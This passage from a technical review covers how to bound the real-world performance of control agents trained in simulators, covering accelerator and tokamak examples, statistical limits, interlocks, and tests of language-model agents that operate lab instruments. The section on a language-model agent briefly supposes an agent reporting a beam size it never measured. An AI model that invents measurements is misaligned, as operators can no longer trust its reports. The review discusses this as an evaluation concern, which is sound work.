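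Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases missed faults. An alarm on observations misses some faults at any threshold. Suppose a quadrupole loses a fifth of its strength. The beam sizes and magnet settings can all stay within their usual ranges, so the Mahalanobis distance stays small, yet every correction has less effect than it did in the simulator. An alarm on the response could detect this because it compares the change in the beam with the change in the magnet. The move from 73 to 74 turns at Injector 2 was an easier case for an observation alarm because the policy's inputs included the turn number.

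A policy's confidence cannot replace either alarm. Munn and colleagues note that uncertainty-based methods can miss a changed environment when the policy is confident but wrong.

A response alarm that judges each step separately can also miss small persistent errors. A single error of half a standard deviation is unremarkable, but if errors are independent, an average error of that size over 100 steps is five standard errors from zero. Averaging over hours could catch a slow rise in losses like the one at 74 turns, as long as nobody keeps recalibrating the alarm on the latest data.

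An alarm that monitors only the controlled parameters can miss a failure. Amorisco and colleagues suggest that in discharge 54002 the plasma may have shifted near the nose while all the controlled parameters stayed close to their targets. The same problem arose in Choi and colleagues' simulated tokamak, where the faulty stored-energy reading stayed near its target.

A team can check whether the instrument's response has changed by making a small known move at regular intervals and comparing the result with earlier ones. This takes a little beam time and briefly disturbs the beam. The check would not reveal a constant offset in a sensor, because the offset cancels when two readings are subtracted, so the team also needs a second sensor that measures the same quantity independently.

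## How far real performance can fall short: bounds and their assumptions

An alarm acts only after something has begun to go wrong. Before handing over an instrument, a team also wants to know how far an agent's real performance could fall below its simulated score, and how much damage the agent could do. Engineers call three different kinds of answer a "bound":

- A *theorem* turns the simulator's error into the largest possible loss of performance. It is certain, but only if someone knows the simulator's error.
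- A *confidence limit* comes from a sample of real runs. It requires no knowledge of the simulator, but it has a stated chance of being wrong and applies only to conditions like those of the sample.
- A *physical limit*, such as a cap on a magnet's current, restricts the harm that any action can do. It holds even for an untested agent, but gives no information about how well the agent will perform.

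### From simulator error to performance error

The standard theorem is the simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh published in 2002. It compares the value of one fixed policy in the simulator with its value on the real machine, where "value" means the expected return, the discounted sum of future rewards. Rewards lie between 0 and R_max, and γ is the discount factor. The lemma needs two measures of the simulator's error:

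- e_R is the largest error in the expected reward for any state and action.
- e_P is the largest error in the probabilities of the next state, measured as a *total variation distance*. This is the biggest difference between the probabilities that the simulator and the machine give to any one event. If the simulator gives a 2 per cent chance of losing the beam and the true chance is 3 per cent, e_P is at least 0.01.

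Let Δ be the largest difference between simulated and real value over all starting states. Three errors contribute to it. The reward at the current step can be wrong by e_R. The simulator can also send a share e_P of the probability to the wrong next state. Since every state is worth between 0 and R_max/(1 − γ), this costs at most e_P R_max/(1 − γ), multiplied by γ because it happens one step later. Finally, even from the correct next state, the simulated and real values can differ by up to Δ, again multiplied by γ. Adding these gives

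Δ ≤ e_R + γ e_P R_max/(1 − γ) + γΔ

and solving for Δ gives the lemma:

Δ ≤ e_R/(1 − γ) + γ e_P R_max/(1 − γ)²

Suppose γ is 0.99, R_max is 1, the rewards are exact and e_P is 0.01. The highest possible return is 100, and the lemma gives a maximum error of 99 (0.99 × 0.01/0.01²). So even if the simulator's probabilities are within 1 per cent at every step, a policy with a perfect simulated score of 100 could score as low as 1 on the machine.

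The true worst case is less severe, as Lobel and Parr (2024) show in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*. The lemma counts a new divergence at every step, including in runs that have already diverged. Lobel and Parr instead track the share of probability on which the simulator and the machine still agree, which is at least (1 − e_P)^t after t steps. With exact rewards, their bound is

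Δ ≤ R_max [ 1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − e_P)) ]

which gives 49.7 in the example. No smaller general bound is possible, because a machine can really lose this much. Suppose the agent earns a reward of 1 for every step with the beam on. In the simulator the beam never fails, so the return is 100. On the machine, each step has a 1 per cent chance of losing the beam for the rest of the run, and the expected return is 50.3. To guarantee a loss of no more than 5, e_P would have to be about 0.0005.

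If a simulator's estimate of each policy's performance is off by at most a certain amount, the policy that scores best in the simulator can perform worse on the real machine than the best available policy by up to twice that amount. This is because the simulator may overrate the chosen policy and underrate a better one.

### A noiseless simulator of a noisy machine

Most instrument readings are continuous and noisy, which makes e_P a poor measure of a simulator's error. Suppose a noiseless simulator predicts a beam size of exactly 200 µm, while the real size varies slightly around that value. The probability of exactly 200 µm is 1 in the simulator and 0 on the machine, so e_P is 1, its largest possible value, even if the real size is always within a nanometre of the prediction. The lemma then allows an error of 9,900 in the return, although the return can't exceed 100.

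Adding realistic noise to the simulator helps less than one might expect. If the simulated and real beam sizes both have a standard deviation of 10 µm and the simulator's average is wrong by only 1 µm, e_P is still 0.04.

Asadi, Misra and Littman (2018), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, use the Wasserstein distance instead. This is the smallest average distance by which probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other, so it is 1 µm for the two noisy beams. If w is the largest such distance after one step, and the rewards are exact, their bound is

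Δ ≤ γ L w / ( (1 − γ)(1 − γK) )

Here L is the most that the reward can change per unit of distance between two states. K is the largest factor by which the distance between two states can grow in one step with the policy in control. Such limits on the rate of change are called Lipschitz constants. Suppose w is 1 µm, the reward changes by at most 0.01 per micrometre, and γ is 0.99:

| K | What happens to a small difference in one step | Largest error, out of 100 |
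| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | It halves | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | It shrinks by a tenth | 9.1 |
| 1.0 | It persists | 99 |

A policy that corrects deviations quickly also removes most of the effect of the simulator's errors. If differences can grow by more than about 1 per cent per step, the formula gives no bound. This happens with an unstable plasma unless the controller can bring it back from every state that the theorem covers. Interlocks also make the constants very large, because two almost identical states can lead to very different rewards, as when the beam trips the machine at 500 µm but not at 499.9 µm.

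Later work avoids using a single worst-case error. *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (2026) estimates the error separately for each state and action. Its bound covers the whole state space with a stated probability but still depends on a Lipschitz constant. *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) gives a version of the lemma that averages the error over only the states that the policy visits in the simulator. A team still needs real measurements to find that average, and could often use the same measurements to improve the simulator. These theorems are more useful for explaining why a gap grows than for estimating its size.

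### Counting harmful runs

A team with real runs can skip the simulator's error and count harmful outcomes directly. In the ARES study, none of the policy's 22 real runs left the beam worse than it had been at the start. Take a worse final beam as the harm, and let p be its true probability. If the runs are independent, the chance of 22 harmless runs is (1 − p)²². The exact 95 per cent upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

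p = 1 − 0.05^(1/22) = 12.7 per cent

If p were above this limit, the team would have had a better than 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one harmful run. The result is therefore compatible with a policy that harms the beam in one run out of ten. If all n runs are harmless, the limit is roughly 3/n, and it takes 299 harmless runs to bring the limit below 1 per cent. One harmful run among the 22 would have raised the limit to 19.8 per cent. The same calculation gives an upper limit on the risk of false clearance if the team counts only cases that passed in the simulator.

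However, the 22 runs took place on only nine days, and runs on the same day shared one alignment and much the same incoming beam. If the day largely determines the outcome, the effective sample size is closer to nine than to 22, and the limit rises to about 28 per cent. Strictly, this is a limit on the share of days on which a similar set of runs would include a harmful one. All nine days may also have shared nearly the same magnet misalignments, in which case the runs give little information about how the policy would perform after someone moved a magnet.

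Zhan and colleagues similarly warn that repeated trials in one building of their smart-home study are not trials in independent buildings. If 240 independent trials in one home produce no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate in that home is 1.2 per cent, but if three buildings show no failures, the upper limit on the share of buildings with a problem is 63 per cent.

### Combining simulated and real trials

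To estimate average performance, a team can add simulated trials to the real ones without assuming that the simulator is accurate:

1. Run a large number of cases in the simulator.
2. Choose a few of them at random and run those on the machine too.
3. For each of these pairs, subtract the simulated result from the real one, and average the differences.
4. Add this average difference to the average simulated result.

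Suppose the average error is 10 µm across 1,000 simulated cases, and in 22 paired simulated and real runs the real error is 18 µm higher on average. The estimated average real error is then 28 µm. A constant error in the simulator cancels out. The remaining uncertainty comes mostly from how much the difference varies between pairs.

Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, add a weight b that controls how much the simulated results count:

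estimate = average of (real − b × simulated) over the pairs + b × average of the other simulated results

With n pairs, k other simulated trials and a correlation ρ between real and simulated results, the best weight and the resulting variance are

b = k/(k + n) × covariance(real, simulated) / variance(simulated)

variance of estimate = [ 1 − ρ² k/(k + n) ] × variance(real) / n

With a correlation of 0.9 and a very large number of simulated trials, the factor in square brackets falls to 0.19. The 22 pairs are then equivalent to 22/0.19, or about 116, real trials. The last column below uses the 278 simulated ARES trials that had no real counterpart.

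| Correlation | Value of 22 pairs with unlimited simulation | Value of 22 pairs with 278 other simulated trials |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 29 real trials | 29 real trials |
| 0.7 | 43 | 40 |
| 0.9 | 116 | 88 |

The choice of weight matters most when the correlation is low. If the weight b is fixed at 1, as in the four-step procedure, and real and simulated results vary equally, adding simulation makes the estimate more precise than real trials alone only when the correlation is above 0.5. Below that, it makes the estimate less precise.

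In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) tested the method on a robot arm. They collected about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and made a 3D model of each from a single photograph. The robot tried to pick up and place each object in reality and in simulation. For each estimate, they used 60 real trials or sets of trials, their simulated counterparts, and hundreds or thousands of extra simulations. They kept b at 1 and used a confidence interval that is valid for any number of trials, as long as the scores lie in a known range.

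| Policy and starting positions | Correlation | Real trials saved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Policy trained on one object | 0.72 | Over 25% |
| General policy, four positions | 0.59 | Over 20% |
| General policy, without the hardest position | −0.05 | None |

With the best weight and unlimited simulation, a correlation of 0.72 should save about half the real trials. The robot team saved less, presumably because it used a fixed weight and a stricter interval. Luo and colleagues' intervals can be narrower, but they depend on a variance estimated from the same small sample. Badithela and colleagues found that intervals from this type of method can contain the true average less often than stated, and that this problem can worsen with more simulated trials.

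The last row shows how much the correlation depends on the choice of cases. The simulator correctly predicted that the fourth position would be the hardest, but it could not predict the smaller differences among the other three.

The guarantee also assumes that the paired cases are a random sample of all the cases. In the robot experiments, the extra simulated objects came from a separate online collection. If those objects were easier to pick up than the toys, the estimate would be too high, and the interval would not account for the error.

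*Beyond Binary Success* (2026) uses a two-stage version, which calculates separate intervals for the simulated average and the correction, then adds them. In Badithela and colleagues' tests, this version needed more simulation to reach the same precision.

### Why pairing is harder on an instrument

A robotics team can measure a tomato's position and copy it into the simulator. Even then, small differences can change the outcome, so Badithela and colleagues averaged each simulated result over 20 slightly different positions. At ARES, the team could match only the target beams, not the hidden state.

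Even a perfect simulator adds little under these conditions. Suppose the target accounts for a quarter of the variance in the real error, and the hidden state accounts for the rest. If the team pairs each real trial with one simulation with a randomly drawn hidden state, the correlation is only 0.25, and 22 pairs are worth about 23 real trials. Averaging the simulation over many hidden states for each target raises the correlation to 0.5, which makes the 22 pairs worth about 29 real trials. To gain more, the team has to measure part of the hidden state, for example by recording the incoming beam before each trial. Inferring the hidden state from the trial's own result would bias the correction, because the paired simulations would then match the machine better than the unpaired ones do.

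*X4Val* (2026) trains a model to predict real results from whatever related data exist, including real runs of earlier policies. It uses these predictions in place of paired simulations, so it doesn't require one-to-one pairs. Many accelerator groups have such data, but the model can't recover hidden conditions that the data don't reflect.

None of these methods helps with a rare failure that the simulator misses. If every simulated case passes, the simulated results don't vary, so they can't correlate with the real ones, and the team has only the binomial bound from its real runs. Luo and colleagues say that rare, severe outcomes and known failure modes need separate tests.

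### A bound on the next run

An average can look good even if some runs are very bad. *Conformal prediction* uses earlier runs of the same frozen policy to give a bound on the next run. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2026) set out the basic method in *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates*. Testers give each of n runs a score, such as its final beam error, and sort the scores from best to worst. For a 95 per cent bound, they take the score in position 0.95(n + 1), rounded up. If the runs are independent and conditions stay the same, the next run has at least a 95 per cent chance of being no worse than this score.

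This works because the next run is equally likely to take any place in the ranking. After 22 runs, the next has a 1 in 23 chance (4.3 per cent) of being the worst so far, so the worst of the 22 scores is the 95 per cent bound. With fewer than 19 runs, the formula gives a position beyond the end of the list, so there is no 95 per cent bound. If only the nine ARES days count as independent, the worst day's score is a 90 per cent bound.

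The 95 per cent is an average over all the samples the team might have drawn. For one particular sample of 22, the chance that the next run is worse than all of them could be higher than 5 per cent. The 95 per cent upper limit on that chance is again 12.7 per cent.

A bound calibrated on simulated runs can fail badly on real data. Dolgov (2026), in *Unreasonable Confidence from Simulator Misspecification*, trained neural networks on computer-generated images to estimate a spacecraft's orientation. He set an error range around each estimate so that it contained the true orientation in 90 per cent of simulated images. On real photographs of a model spacecraft, the ranges contained the true orientation only 21 to 38 per cent of the time under diffuse light, and 9 to 15 per cent under a harsh lamp. The simulator had left out sharp reflections, hard shadows and overexposed pixels. Nothing in the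 networks' output showed that the ranges had become unreliable.

*Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization* (2026) proves that if the total variation distance between the calibration and operating conditions is at most d, the bound's success rate falls by at most d. The success rate under the harsh lamp fell by at least 75 percentage points, so the distance between the simulated and real conditions must have been at least 0.75, out of a maximum of 1.

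*Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (2024) widens the bound in advance, assuming the real runs lie within a known distance of the simulated ones. Justifying that distance usually requires real runs, which the team could use for calibration directly. *Model-Free Assessment of Simulator Fidelity via Quantile Curves* (2025) compares simulation and reality in many independent scenarios. To bound the gap in 90 per cent of scenarios, it takes the 95th percentile of the measured gaps, which already include an allowance for sampling error. The result describes the share of scenarios with a small gap and does not predict a single future run.

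### After drift or retraining

These guarantees apply to the machine and the policy that produced the data. A policy might harm the beam in 2 per cent of runs during a spring test but in 20 per cent by autumn, when the limit of 12.7 per cent would no longer hold.

| Guarantee | If the machine drifts | If the team retrains the policy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Simulation lemma | The measured e_R and e_P may be too small | It still holds if they cover every state and action |
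| Binomial limit | It describes the machine as it was | It describes the old policy |
| Combined estimate | The average real-minus-simulated difference is out of date | The team needs new real runs |
| Conformal bound | It fails more often, by up to the total variation distance | It can fail completely, because the new policy may reach different states |

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues give an example of a bound that fails after the policy changes, although the machine stays the same. Their system responds in the opposite direction from its model, like a steering magnet connected backwards. In accelerator terms, the model predicts that a positive command moves the beam away from the wall, but on the real machine it takes a negative command to do that. During calibration, the policy gives only negative commands, so every run is safe. The team measures the model's error in these runs and designs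 a new controller with a safety margin of that size. Near the wall, the new controller gives a large positive command to keep the beam away, which drives the beam into the wall. The larger command also makes the model's error exceed the margin.

To avoid this, they limit how much each update can increase the model's error, enlarge the margin by that amount in advance, and collect new runs before the next update. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) also keeps the new policy close to a baseline by capping how much more likely any action can become.

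Tangri and Calliess designed their method, Dejavu, for an unlimited series of updates. A safe baseline policy operates the machine while the team trains a candidate in the simulator and freezes it. The team then estimates the candidate's average cost from the baseline's real runs, before the candidate has controlled the machine. They weight each run by how likely the candidate is to choose the same sequence of actions, relative to the baseline, so a sequence that the candidate is twice as likely to choose counts twice. The candidate replaces the baseline only if the upper limit on its cost is below the permitted level. A poor simulator leads to more rejected candidates and uses more real data, but does not weaken the guarantee.

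Repeated testing requires an overall limit on mistakes. If twenty unsafe candidates each had an independent 5 per cent chance of passing, at least one would pass 64 per cent of the time. Dejavu divides a fixed allowance for mistakes into shares of 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on, which never total more than the whole, and carries some of it over when a candidate passes. In the experiments, the chance of ever deploying an unsafe policy was at most 10 per cent, including a 2.5 per cent chance that the first policy was unsafe.

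The method would be hard to use at ARES. The baseline must choose its actions partly at random, so it sometimes does what the candidate would do, but the ARES policy always gives the same action for the same observation. Dejavu also needs a lot of data. Two of its three tests allowed up to 10 million steps on the "real" system, which was itself a simulator. At a thousand steps a day, 10 million steps would take 27 years. The guarantee covers the average cost, so individual runs can still be harmful. It also assumes independent runs on a machine that doesn't change, and Tangri and Calliess leave drifting systems to future work.

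### Action limits and interlocks

Physical limits hold for any policy, because they don't depend on how it chooses its actions. At ARES, Kaiser and colleagues limited the policy to steering angles of up to 2 milliradians, although the magnets can reach 6.2. Suppose a beam enters such a magnet along the centre of the pipe, 10 mm from the wall. Two metres further on, an angle of 2 milliradians would have moved the beam by 4 mm, while 6.2 milliradians would have moved it by 12.4 mm, into the wall. Within the smaller range, no policy can steer the beam into the wall at that point using this magnet alone.

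This calculation also depends on assumptions, such as the beam energy. If the energy is half the expected value, the same magnetic field bends the beam about twice as far. The team also has to check the worst combination of all five magnets and the incoming beam. Drift can change that worst case, but a generous margin can allow for it. The control system or the power supply should enforce the limit, because an update can remove a limit that exists only in the agent's code, and a unit error can make it fail.

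Limiting the size of each step gives other protections time to act, but it doesn't reduce the harm possible at the edge of the agent's range. The ARES policy can change a steering angle by only 0.2 milliradians at a time, so it needs ten steps to go from the centre of its range to the edge.

An interlock limits how long a harmful condition can last. If a beam carries 100 kilowatts and the interlock stops it within a millisecond, at most 100 joules reach the wall after the limit is crossed. At a hundredth of the beam current and the same particle energy, at most 1 joule reaches the wall, which is a good reason to train at low current, as the Injector 2 team did. These figures are for a single trip. An agent that trips the machine 50 times can do 50 times as much damage, so a team should also limit the number of trips.

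The interlock must have a sensor that detects the harm, a suitable threshold and a fast enough response. It can also fail, and a harmful failure is more likely if an agent relies on it more often than human operators do. If an interlock fails once in 10,000 uses and operators trigger it ten times a year, one failure is expected every 1,000 years. If an agent triggers the same interlock 1,000 times a year, one failure is expected every ten years.

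Stopping is also safer on some machines than on others. An accelerator can usually switch its beam off within a fraction of a second, but a tokamak's protection system can't remove the plasma's energy so easily, and an abrupt stop can cause a disruption. Setting limits on the plasma current and heating before the discharge protects the machine more reliably, because it reduces the energy a disruption can release.

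## Language-model agents that operate instruments

A cap on a magnet's current limits a language model as effectively as a small neural network, but simulator tests are harder to apply to a language model. The ARES policy always receives thirteen numbers and returns five, while a language model receives text, including error messages, and may respond with a program nobody has seen before.

### Imitating the interface as well as the physics

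Suppose a language model takes over the five-magnet task. It looks up the magnets' names, writes a script that changes one magnet's setting and reads the camera, and gets a timeout error from the camera server. Its next step depends on the wording of the error, the tool descriptions, what happened earlier in the session and the version of the model. It might wait and try again, restart the server, or report a beam size it never measured. Cheetah can calculate where the electrons land, but it doesn't simulate the camera server. A simulator for this agent has to reproduce tool names, units, permissions, delays and error messages as well as the beam.

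Cai, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Instrument-Centered AI Agents for Table-Top Science Experiments*, built a simulator for testing agents on condensed-matter physics experiments. Their software connects an agent to laboratory instruments through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way for language models to call other programs. For testing, they connect the agent in the same way to virtual instruments, which accept the same kinds of commands as real ones and return values interpolated from recorded measurements. The team used these virtual instruments to create 37 tasks, such as sweeping a voltage and a magnetic field and working out a device's capacitance from the result.

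Ten combinations of model and agent program attempted each task five times. They met 70 to 83 per cent of the grading criteria for taking measurements, but only 28 to 46 per cent of the criteria for analysing them. Mistakes in operating the instruments accounted for about 1.5 per cent of what was missing from the answers. The models, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-codex, have since been superseded, so the scores are a poor guide to current agents.

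The team then gave nine of the combinations a clean set of reference data and asked only for the analysis. The share of analysis criteria met rose by an average of 26 percentage points. Long sessions full of tool calls may have made the agents' reasoning worse, or the agents may have collected poorer data than the reference set. The comparison can't separate these explanations because the session and the data both changed. Testing analysis alone would have overestimated how well the same agents analyse data they collect themselves.

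The low rate of operating mistakes should also be interpreted cautiously, because most of the virtual instruments had no drift, hysteresis or interference between channels. There was no penalty for waiting, so the agents had no reason to prefer a quick measurement to a slow one. On live equipment, a person has to approve each change an agent proposes, but the test software approved everything automatically. The results therefore do not show what an agent does after a refusal.

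As in the smart-home study, each score belongs to a whole configuration, since Cai and colleagues tested each model in its maker's own software.

### A chemical analyser that replays a measured plate

*Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues, November 2026) reports tests of one agent on both a real instrument and a simulated one. The instrument was a liquid chromatograph joined to a mass spectrometer (LC-MS). The chromatograph separates the compounds in a sample, and the spectrometer helps to identify them by their mass. Chemists at the University of Toronto wanted to know which of six oxidants, at which of four amounts, would turn the most p-toluidine into an orange azo dye. They prepared the 24 reactions and four controls by hand in the wells of a plastic plate. The agent had to choose which well to inject next, interpret the data and rank the oxidants.

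The agent cannot command the instrument directly. Software checks each request against limits a researcher has approved, including the permitted wells, the measurement method and the number of injections. Software on the instrument's computer also checks that the instrument is free and that its queue has room.

On the real instrument, 26 of the 28 wells gave usable data, and the agent flagged the other two as probable sample-transfer failures. Potassium permanganate at the highest amount produced the most dye, and no other oxidant reached a tenth of that response. The instrument maker's software selected the same condition from the same data, and three organic chemists agreed with the agent's identification of the dye. The software checks refused or deferred 12 of the agent's 465 tool calls. Six of these would have repeated an identical call or queued a well that was already waiting.

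About 20 minutes after approving this campaign, the researcher asked for all the wells, so the campaign could not show how good the agent is at choosing among them. The team therefore ran the agent again with the same analysis tools and checks, but with a simulator in place of the instrument. When the agent requested a well, the simulator returned the file that the real instrument had recorded for it. The agent, running on Claude Opus 5, had to find the best well within a fixed number of injections.

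| Injections allowed | Campaigns that found the best well | Chance that a random choice includes it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 or 2 | 0 of 6 | 4 or 7% |
| 4 | 2 of 3 | 14% |
| 8 | 3 of 3 | 29% |
| 12 | 3 of 3 | 43% |
| 16 to 24 | 7 of 7 | 57 to 86% |
| 28 | 1 of 1 | 100% |

The agent typically reached the best well at about its seventh injection, compared with an average of 14.5 for a random order. When it was allowed 28 injections, enough for the whole plate, it worked through the wells in order and reached the best one at the 21st. An agent's efficiency in a simulator can therefore depend on a budget that the tester chose for convenience.

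Random choice is a weak baseline, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. On this plate, every permanganate well produced more dye than any well with another oxidant. A fixed rule could therefore test one amount of each oxidant, then the remaining amounts of the best one. Not counting repeats of failed injections, it would reach the best well within nine injections, or within six if it started with the highest amounts. The replay shows that the agent can make sensible choices, but gives no reason to prefer it to a short script. The success rates are also uncertain. Three successes in three attempts are compatible with a true rate as low as 37 per cent, and all 23 campaigns used the same plate.

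### What the replay keeps and what it removes

Replay is a good test of the steps between a request and a conclusion. The files contain real overlapping peaks and failed transfers, so the agent has to interpret the kind of data it would receive in the laboratory. The team can check whether the agent matches each file to the right well and stays within its limits. The team can also catch invented results, which the ARES policy cannot produce. In all 23 campaigns, the agent named a condition as best only after measuring it.

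Replay also makes experiments easier to repeat. *ChemWorld* (2026) notes that samples, instrument access and the time each experiment takes limit how often physical laboratories can repeat an experiment under exactly matched conditions. With replay, Liu and colleagues could vary the injection limit without preparing another plate.

The plate was well suited to testing with recorded files because the chemists had stopped the reactions before the measurements began, so the agent's choices should have had little effect on the contents of the wells. If the agent had been choosing when to sample an ongoing reaction, a recorded file would have been correct only for the time at which it was recorded.

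Even on a finished plate, the replay did not reproduce how a real instrument's results vary between injections. The simulator held only the latest valid file for each well, or the latest failed file if none was valid. Requesting the same well twice therefore returned identical data, although the real measurements had an estimated uncertainty of about 13 per cent. An agent that used repeats to estimate the noise would conclude that there was none. The replay also omitted any fault that a second injection had cured, and an agent could never clear a fault that had persisted.

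When a simulator replays recorded measurements, detector drift stays tied to particular wells instead of following the order in which the agent measures them. If the detector lost sensitivity during the original measurements, the wells measured last would have readings that were too low, and the agent would get those low readings even if it requested those wells first.

The same applies to contamination. If 1 per cent of the strongest sample stayed in the injector, it would add a false dye signal to the next sample, equal to 1 per cent of the strongest sample's signal. That is about as much as ammonium persulfate, one of the weakest oxidants, produced in its best well. The agent could cause this error on the real instrument by measuring a weak well straight after the strongest, but the order of measurements has no effect in the replay.

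In a simulator, instrument faults appear only if someone programs them. The simulated instrument could reproduce a full queue or two users competing for access because the developers had thought of both. They could also add an empty solvent bottle or a blocked needle, but they would have to decide what data and error messages each fault should produce. Some safeguards went untested even on the real instrument, where nobody used the emergency stop.

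### Requests that no record can answer

A plate of 28 wells gives the agent few experiments to choose from. A scientist would often want something else, such as a new oxidant or a check on the pipettes, and a simulator that only replays recorded data has no measurement to return. *TwinLab-Bench* (Wan and Zhu, 2026) uses a second language model to simulate the laboratory. This model searches a real laboratory's records for the requested result and, if the laboratory never did the experiment, runs small programs fitted to that laboratory's data.

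A language model performs this role badly without such support. Wan and Zhu reissued requests that real laboratories had made and compared the answers with the records. A model given only a description of the task departed from the record in 41 per cent of cases, a model with access to the laboratory's files in 14 per cent, and the full system in 2 per cent. The full system also gave inconsistent answers to 4 per cent of repeated requests, which the agent under test could mistake for instrument noise.

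The fitted programs were rebuilt without some of the recorded conditions and then tested on them. The median error was 0.74 per cent for conditions between the remaining ones and 2.47 per cent for conditions outside their range. These figures come from three of the 52 tasks and apply close to the existing data. If neither the records nor the literature constrains a quantity, the system reports this as a limit of the simulation instead of making up a number.

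The agents found these laboratories difficult, and the highest average score, achieved by Claude Fable 5.2, was 45 out of 100. In one task, a sugar measurement came out about 30 per cent too low. Claude Opus 5.5 checked the pipettes with water and ruled them out as the cause, but it never tested the transfer of one microlitre of sample, which was delivering only about 70 per cent of the intended volume. An agent that makes this mistake could misdiagnose the same fault on a real bench, so this kind of test is closer to operating an instrument than a chemistry question is.

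A language model may have read the published result during training, so testing it on records introduces a confounder that doesn't affect the accelerator policies. Wan and Zhu tested for this by changing the hidden facts about a laboratory but not the agent's starting documents. The agent's conclusion followed the new facts in 8 of the 10 altered laboratories where a verdict was possible. When no experiments were allowed, neither of the two models tested passed any task. Memorized results therefore seem to explain little of the scores.

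Synthetic data avoid the problem of memorisation but can be too easy. In *STARGAZER*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked agents to find planets from the small movements the planets cause in their stars. The best agent solved 80 per cent of the easy synthetic cases, but none of the eight models solved any of the 20 cases with real telescope data. Only part of this gap can be attributed to simulation, because the real cases may also have been harder, and even on the hard synthetic cases the highest pass rate was only about 6 per cent.

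An agent may eventually build its own test environment. The system in Bai, Zhao and colleagues' *Self-Building Labs* (2026) designs a laboratory, its digital twin and the workflows that run there. If the agent misunderstands the equipment, the same error could enter both the workflow and the twin, and the workflow would pass the test. Someone should check the twin against measurements that the agent did not choose.

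### When the tools misbehave

Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026) studied the interface on its own in *AgentRobustBench*, which first appeared in May 2026 as *When Simulation Lies*. They took 199 tasks in which a model has to call the right software tool and altered them in 22 ways, each based on a documented fault or an earlier study. They tested 21 models, most with between 1.5 and 32 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

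| What changed | Example | Typical fall in accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The text the model reads | Typing errors in the request | Under 5 percentage points |
| The available tools | A second tool with the same name | 10 to 20 points |
| The information for choosing a tool | A misleading name or description | About 40 points |
| The result of a call | A timeout or server error | About 30 points |

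Noisy text, the change closest to adding sensor noise in an accelerator simulator, harmed performance the least, and misleading tool names harmed it the most. Models often picked a tool whose name suggested speed or low cost even when its description listed a higher cost. The equivalent at a microscope would be choosing a "fast scan" that exposes the sample to a larger dose. Larger models were more accurate on clean tasks, but they were not consistently more robust to these changes.

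The team also applied domain randomisation. They trained a model with 3 billion parameters on altered requests, tools and descriptions, but not on failed calls. Misleading descriptions lowered its accuracy by 33 points, compared with 45 points for the same model trained on clean tasks. The drop from failed calls also shrank, from 32 to 23 points, apparently because the model had become less likely to give up. Accuracy on the clean tasks hardly changed.

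These were single requests to ordinary software, not instruments, where retrying after an error can be a mistake. The benchmark gives full marks to a model that makes the correct call after an error, but a timeout doesn't prove that the first command failed. If a motor has already moved by 1 millimetre and only the confirmation was lost, repeating the command moves it another millimetre. A repeated injection uses up sample. Liu and colleagues' software blocked duplicate requests, which shows that the problem arises in practice.

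A simulator for instrument agents should include timeouts where the command failed and timeouts where it succeeded. A good agent reads the instrument's state before deciding whether to repeat the command. The grader needs to examine the simulated instrument's state as well as the agent's final answer, because the agent may reach a correct answer through a wasteful or dangerous series of actions.

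### The tests that current deployments report

Language models already operate real instruments, and published accounts often give more detail about their safeguards than about any simulator test. One example is the agent at the Advanced Light Source, which has to find the right signals among more than 230,000 channels. According to *Agentic AI Enables Advanced Light Source Experiments*, from Berkeley Lab's ATAP Division, the agent first writes a complete plan, which a person can review. Software then inspects the generated code without running it, and the code normally runs in a restricted environment with rules on what it may read and write. The account mentions no simulator test.

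Code inspection and simulation catch different faults. Inspection can find a forbidden command but can't establish whether a permitted magnet change is sensible. A virtual accelerator could catch a script that uses the wrong unit or channel. It would help less with one of the agent's demonstrations, which measured how beam size depends on whether a magnet gap is opening or closing. A simulator without hysteresis would return the same beam size in both directions, so a test could show that the script runs but not that it waits long enough at each point.

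Anthropic opened a research preview of its Model Hardware Standard on 27 August 2026. The standard gives laboratory devices common read and write commands and a file that describes each device and the safety limits its software will enforce. QuEra, a quantum-computing company, used it to let an agent develop a controller that restores a laser to its required frequency without human help 99.3 per cent of the time. Anthropic's announcement doesn't report a simulator test, and Anthropic plans to build further safety evaluations with its partners during the preview. noze's *Model Hardware Standard*, a summary of the pilots, refers to six deliberate faults at Carnegie Mellon University, so at least one partner seems to have tested fault handling.

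According to noze, the agent in all four published pilots was meant to produce a fixed script that then runs without it. This makes testing much easier, because a team can run the script repeatedly in a simulator and measure its failures on the machine, as it would for any other controller. The results would stay valid if the language model changed, as long as the new model did not rewrite the script.

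Physical faults are harder to anticipate. At Genentech, some protein samples foamed and caused errors, which Claude treated as software bugs until researchers explained that the cause was physical. A simulator that produces only software errors would reward an agent for treating every error as a software bug.

Schmidgall and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini in the Real-World*, connected a system of Google's Gemini agents to a partly automated reactor that grows thin materials from gases. The system adapted recipes to the laboratory's equipment, and three semiconductors each grew as a single layer at the first attempt. Another experiment produced a layered material resembling the intended one, though its atomic structure still needs confirmation. The paper's abstract mentions no simulator test. The three first-attempt successes show that those recipes worked,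 but they are too few to show how often other recipes would fail. More recently, Gemini 4 Argon and a robotic laboratory found and validated a new chemical reaction in 31 days, as Fraga (2026) reports in *Gemini e laboratório robótico descobrem nova reação química em apenas 31 dias*.

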